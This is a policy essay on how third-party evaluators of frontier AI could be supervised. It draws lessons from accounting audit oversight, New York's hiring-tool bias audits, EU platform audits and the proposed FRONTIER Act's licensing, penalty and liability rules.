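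The test shows what an evaluator can do when it knows it is being examined, but not how hard it will work on an ordinary job. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding some tests in routine work. This would be difficult in frontier AI because an evaluator with six possible clients would notice a seventh. A real developer would therefore have to help disguise the test. Another limitation is that planted faults resemble known ones.

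Written exams for individual staff are easier to organise but also easier to cheat on. In 2022 the accounting firm EY paid the SEC $100 million after employees cheated on exams, including tests of professional ethics. In 2024 KPMG's Dutch firm received a $25 million fine because hundreds of staff had shared answers to training tests.

Frontier AI evaluators have no certification exam yet. Kalkar and colleagues write that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying them exist. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities.

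### Rotation, signatures and registers

Rotation rules limit how long an auditor may check the same client. In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's audit must hand over after five years. The EU generally makes such companies change audit firms after ten years, though countries can allow extensions. A new auditor may find problems the old one let pass, which gives an auditor who expects to be replaced a reason not to let them pass. But rotation doesn't prevent leniency in the first year, when the new auditor also knows least about the client.

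Most frontier AI evaluators are less than ten years old, so a limit for AI would have to be shorter. With three qualified evaluators and three-year terms, each would return to a developer after six years away. If there were only two, they would take turns, and each would know that if it judged the other's work harshly, the other might do the same to it three years later.

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a senior official at the licensed evaluator, or IVO, would certify that each report was accurate and left out nothing material, making one person answerable for it. Evidence from accounting on whether signatures improve audits is mixed. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found signs of better audits after Britain made partners sign in their own names. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, found little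 change after American firms began naming the partner. Signing a report doesn't reveal its mistakes, and an official who sincerely believes a biased conclusion will still sign it.

Conflict registers and the self-audits in the FRONTIER Act's licensing rules both depend on honest entries. A supervisor could catch false entries by checking a sample against share and employment records, but the bill doesn't expressly require that.

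### How inspectors check accountants

An inspector can repeat an evaluator's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, or review the evaluator's files to see whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A file review costs much less and can catch a missing test or an unexplained change of wording, but it may miss invented data or a bad method that the evaluator followed carefully.

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks audit firms by reviewing their files. Every year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, mostly ones they consider risky and a few at random, then read selected parts of the files and question the staff. In the most serious category of deficiency, the firm issued its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

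| Share of inspected audits with such a deficiency | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% |
| The four largest US firms | 26% | 20% |

These figures are alarming for an industry with licences, exams and more than two decades of inspections. But an auditor can do too little work on accounts that happen to be right, so the figures do not mean that 39% of companies published false accounts.

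Inspection results also don't show how common poor audits are, because inspectors favor audits that are likely to have problems. Suppose a firm does 20 risky audits, half of them deficient, and 80 ordinary ones, a tenth of them deficient, so that 18% of all its audits are deficient. An inspector who chooses ten risky audits and two ordinary ones should expect to find about 43% of them deficient. The published rate could fall the following year just because the inspector chose a different mix of audits. A fall from 46% to 39% is therefore encouraging but weak evidence that audits improved.

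### A similar board for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have final approval of its standards, and it could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. They hope a body outside government could keep up with the private sector.

The oversight body that Kalkar and colleagues describe would review some evaluations at random, along with those that had the largest consequences and those that drew credible complaints. It would accept each one, accept it with corrections or declare it materially deficient. An evaluator whose conclusion was unsupported would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense.

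A deficiency rate would mean very little in such a small field. If the FRONTIER Act covered six developers and each received the minimum of two reports a year, there would be only 12 reports a year. But a supervisor could read all 12 files, which the PCAOB could never do with thousands of company audits.

Evaluators' files must be detailed enough for an inspector to check their work. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) warns that oversight begins too late without records made as the work happens. For an AI evaluation, these would include the exact model version, the settings, all the transcripts, the discarded trials and every draft of the report. The drafts would show an inspector whether the evaluator had changed "we could not establish whether the problem was fixed" to "identified and addressed" after the developer's comments.

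Security rules such as Illinois's limits on note-taking and copying could leave an auditor's file almost empty. The FRONTIER Act would also let developers restrict which documents their annual auditors keep. A supervisor might then find little more than a signed conclusion. Storing a sealed copy of the evidence at the developer's premises, where the supervisor could open it, would protect trade secrets and still allow inspection. Legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential, may be another obstacle. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, recommends that developers review the role of privilege as they prepare for Illinois's audits.

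The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the possibility that, with roughly five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments faster and more independently than a new private industry. A supervisor able to read every file would already have some of the necessary experts. It would still need many more people to run the tests, and somebody else would then have to check its work. For that reason, Kalkar and colleagues want the oversight body to stay out of evaluation.

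### Penalties short of closure

King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says IVOs face a "stark binary incentive" under the FRONTIER Act because they must do rigorous work or lose their licence. He also expects competition to help, because no developer wants an evaluator known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. However, a thorough evaluator may look slow to a company waiting to release a product.

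Closing an evaluator is a penalty better suited to fraud than to ordinary carelessness. A supervisor with no milder penalty will usually do nothing, especially when no other organisation can take over the evaluator's work.

The payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 with €1.9 billion missing. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined its auditor, EY, €500,000 and barred the firm from taking new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients for two years. The fine was tiny for a firm of EY's size, but the ban prevented it from winning new audit business from such clients while letting existing clients keep their auditor.

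A ban on new clients would be a weaker penalty in AI, because an evaluator might already work for every frontier developer. Making the evaluator repeat a bad evaluation without pay would hurt it more and give the public a better result. Kalkar and colleagues also propose pausing new assignments and reviewing the evaluator's designation after serious or repeated failures.

### New York City's hiring tools

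New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain an annual bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish a summary. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool favours candidates of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. The law sets no minimum for this ratio. If a tool selects 25% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

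The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgement on everything the audit covers. The auditor can't have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't be employed by the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The city does not license auditors or test their competence.

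In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. The other employers may not have broken the law, since an employer largely decides for itself whether the law covers its software. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. This may be because hiring tools are fairer than critics fear, or because employers with bad results decided that the law did not apply to them.

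Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. The auditors struggled to get data and disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. *Auditing Work* concludes that the law failed to establish an effective auditing regime, partly because it left auditors, vendors and employers to settle its meaning among themselves.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The city department in charge had received only two complaints in two years, and three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the right place. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

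That comparison is a second check of the supervisor's work, and it is the most useful evidence to come out of the law. A complaint-based system was unlikely to work, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them. Complaints would be just as unlikely to reveal a lenient evaluator to an AI regulator, because the developer is happy with the report and the public can't see the evidence behind it.

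### The EU's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 makes them pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Its independence rules go well beyond New York's:

- The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to for 12 months afterwards.
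- The same organisation may not audit a platform for more than ten consecutive years.
- The fee may not depend on the result.
- The auditor must have proven expertise in risk management, technical competence, objectivity and professional ethics.

The platform still chooses the auditor, and the Act creates no licence or inspections for auditors. The Commission does receive the complete report, including passages that the platform removes from the public version.

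Large accounting firms did much of the work for the first audit reports, which came out in late 2024. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, and KPMG audited TikTok. X hired FTI Consulting, and the foundation behind Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a specialist in auditing algorithms.

These auditors gave several large platforms negative overall opinions. The platforms had passed on most duties, but a single failed duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative. These opinions count against the idea that an auditor paid by its client will never report a failure.

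It is unclear whether the auditors looked hard enough. The Act's most important duty is to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to children or elections, but there is no agreed way to measure compliance with it. EU rules require a platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. An auditor that accepts them is checking the company against the company's own standard, as an Illinois auditor will do with a safety framework. Some auditors also declined to reach conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating, even though the public most needed answers on those duties.

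Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) predicted part of this in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*. They warned that big audit firms would bring their standardised routines with them, and that tight deadlines and subcontracting would weaken more ambitious technical work.

The Commission can check auditors indirectly by comparing their reports with the findings of its own investigations. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. If an auditor had approved a practice that the Commission later found illegal, the Commission would have good reason to examine that auditor's other reports, although the Act doesn't let it fine auditors.

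### Supervision in the American laws

Illinois, California and the FRONTIER Act deal mostly with who may evaluate, and much less with checking the work afterwards.

| Measure | How an evaluator gets in | What officials can check later | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer finds a competent auditor | A redacted report | No agency supervises auditors |
| California SB 813 | The state designates it | An annual report on methods and changes in funding | Developers need not use a designated evaluator |
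| California AB 1405 | It registers | Supporting records must exist for ten years | Registration is no sign of quality |
| FRONTIER Act: annual audit | The developer finds a competent auditor | A redacted report, and probably a full one | The auditor has no licence to lose |
| FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | The Commerce Department licenses it | The full report and evidence; a repeat assessment | No regular inspections and no fines for IVOs |

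Illinois has the first compulsory audits of frontier developers, but also the weakest supervision of the auditors. If an auditor passes a developer that ignored its own safety framework, no agency is responsible for finding out. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. Investigators could therefore read the report after a disaster, but that would be a poor substitute for routine checks. The state could fix much of this by giving a state agency an explicit right to read a sample of unredacted reports and the auditors' working papers.

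California will know more about who its evaluators are, but losing a designation under SB 813 may do an evaluator little harm. The scheme is voluntary, so the evaluator would still be allowed to work. The designation's value depends on whether customers and insurers start asking for it.

The FRONTIER Act's July text has by far the strongest powers. Rep. Lori Trahan's revised bill still relies on independent verification organizations (IVOs), as does the MONITOR Act, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). But as of 29 November, Trahan had published only a summary of her revised bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

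Under the July text, the Commerce Department would have to revoke a licence if the IVO's methods became obsolete, the IVO departed seriously from its approved plan, or the plan was materially misleading. If a model the IVO had verified proved inadequately protected, the IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

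This defence encourages IVOs to report problems, but also to list every conceivable weakness. A report with 80 recommendations protects the IVO that wrote it and may make the two that matter hard to find. The bill partly guards against this. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would then have seven days to sign an opinion on whether that response was adequate. An IVO that approved a weak response would find it hard to blame the developer later.

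The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation, but its fines of up to $1 million a day apply only to developers. A dishonest IVO could lose its licence, and general federal law on lying to the government might apply. If a report is careless but not dishonest, the U.S. House of Representatives text leaves it to the department to write rules on corrective action. The bill also sets no limit on how long an IVO may serve the same developer.

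Someone inside an IVO might know that a manager had softened a report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations of its rules. The bill does provide a confidential channel for reporting critical safety incidents, but a softened report does not count as one. A protected channel for evaluators' staff would cost little and could reveal pressure that isn't recorded in any file.

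### Whether injured people can sue the evaluator

Supporters of immunity fear that lawsuits would keep small evaluators out of the market. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A nonprofit with $20 million could not pay damages on that scale and might not find an insurer willing to cover them. That could leave the work to firms with few assets to lose. Evaluators who feared lawsuits might also hedge every conclusion until it was useless.

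The argument for liability is that it makes carelessness more expensive. The Institute for Security and Technology extends this argument to frontier AI regulation as a whole, saying that liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, would create consequences for breaching the other duties. Lawsuits can also uncover evidence that a supervisor missed, because a court can order a company to hand over its emails.

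The July text gives IVOs broad immunity, with an exception only for wilful misconduct, which it defines by reference to a federal law that protects makers of emergency medical products. Recklessness does not meet that definition, and neither does any conduct by an IVO that followed its obligations and the department's guidance. The exception also covers only death and serious physical injury. If an IVO knowingly hid a flaw and the model then caused $2 billion of damage to computer systems without hurting anyone, the systems' owners could not sue the IVO.

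This goes further than it needs to, because the law can protect evaluators from ruin over an honest mistake without protecting those that lie. Brundage and colleagues propose narrower safe harbours that would avoid leaving a gap in liability and would apply only if the auditor had followed established best practice.

Another option is to cap liability. German law limits what the auditor of a listed company owes for ordinary negligence to €16 million, with no such limit for intentional or grossly negligent breaches. Suppose an AI evaluator earns $5 million for an assessment and owes up to five times its fee for negligence. In the invented example from earlier, a harsh report costs the evaluator $4 million on average, and it would lose $30 million if someone exposed a false pass. Liability raises that loss to $55 million. With a 5% chance of exposure, softening the report would cost $2.75 million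 on average, which is still less than the cost of a harsh report. With a 15% chance, softening would cost $8.25 million. Liability therefore deters softening much more when somebody also inspects the evaluator's work.

Even then, compensation can take many years. After the PIP scandal broke in 2010, German courts rejected claims against TÜV Rheinland, while French courts disagreed for years before appeal courts held it negligent in 2021. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices themselves, though they had to act on signs of a problem. Lawmakers who want evaluators to be liable for missing something should therefore specify what evaluators have to look at.

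### When the supervisor is the problem

A supervisor needs the same rare skills as the evaluators, and the people who have them can usually earn more elsewhere. New York's Comptroller found that the city department lacked the technical expertise to assess hiring tools and had not consulted the city's own technology office. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department set up expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences. Many of those experts would come from evaluators and developers, so the panels would need conflict-of-interest rules too.

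When staff move between a supervisor and the firms it inspects, they can bring confidential information with them, which is a worse problem than a shared outlook. From 2015, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from former PCAOB employees it had hired and from one who still worked there. KPMG staff then went back over some of those audits and altered the files. The firm paid the SEC $50 million in 2019. The PCAOB's published deficiency rates are reliable only if firms don't know in advance which audits it will inspect. An AI supervisor that used hidden proficiency tests would have the same weakness.

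Supervisors can also have financial interests. The head of Germany's audit regulator lost his job after admitting he had traded Wirecard shares in 2020, while his office was looking into the company's audits.

Politicians can weaken a supervisor that is doing its job. In 2011 the PCAOB considered making companies change audit firms regularly. Accounting firms and many companies objected, the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 in 2013 to forbid such a rule, and the board dropped the idea. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate left that out of the final law. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an AI oversight body may need protection from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps. This protection would also make it harder for the public to remove a supervisor that had grown too close to the industry, so the body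 should at least have to publish its inspection results.

An outside body can also check the supervisor, as the Comptroller did in New York. The Government Accountability Office's annual reports under the FRONTIER Act could do some of this, but they would not specifically have to examine the quality of IVOs' assessments. Congress could add that duty and let the office have outside experts review a few completed assessments each year, then compare their findings with the Commerce Department's.
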